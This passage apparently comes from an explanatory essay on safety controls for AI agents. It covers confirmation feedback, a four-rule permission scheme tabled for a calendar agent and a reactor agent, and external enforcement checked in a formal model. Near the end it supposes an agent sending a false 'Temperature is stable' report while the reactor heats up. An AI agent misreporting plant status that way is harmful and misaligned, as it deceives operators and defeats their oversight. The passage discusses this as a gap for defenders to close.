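**Confirmation.** Leveson and Thomas describe a common flaw in which a controller assumes its previous command worked, especially when it gets no feedback. At 10:15 the reactor agent might tell the operator to restore interlock 4, and at 10:20 to restart the feed, even though the operator was on the phone and missed the first message. A status signal from the interlock would prevent this. The signal is also better evidence than the operator typing "done", since the operator may have restored the wrong interlock.

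If the agent asks people to confirm everything, they will soon click without reading. Doshi and colleagues try to avoid this by sorting an agent's actions into four groups, only one of which needs a person's confirmation. The last column of the table applies their scheme to the reactor:

| Rule | Calendar agent | Reactor agent |
|---|---|---|
| Always block | Sending private details to people who should not have them | Telling the operator to bypass interlock 4 while the feed is on |
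| Always require | Emailing every attendee after a change | Notifying the shift supervisor after a bypass |
| Allow without asking | Sending the first notification of a change | Displaying routine temperature readings |
| Ask a person | Including private information in an email | Restarting the feed after a bypass |

The researchers want a separate program to enforce the rules, so that safety doesn't depend on the agent following them. So far they have checked this in a formal model, a mathematical description of the agent and its tools. With the rules enforced, software searched every sequence of steps up to a fixed length and found none that leaked private data. They have not yet tested whether users are more attentive when the agent asks less often.

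Their rules control where information goes and the order in which the agent acts, but not whether its statements are true. The agent could send "Temperature is stable" to the right person at the right moment while the reactor was heating up. To stop that message, the enforcing program would need its own connection to the thermometers.
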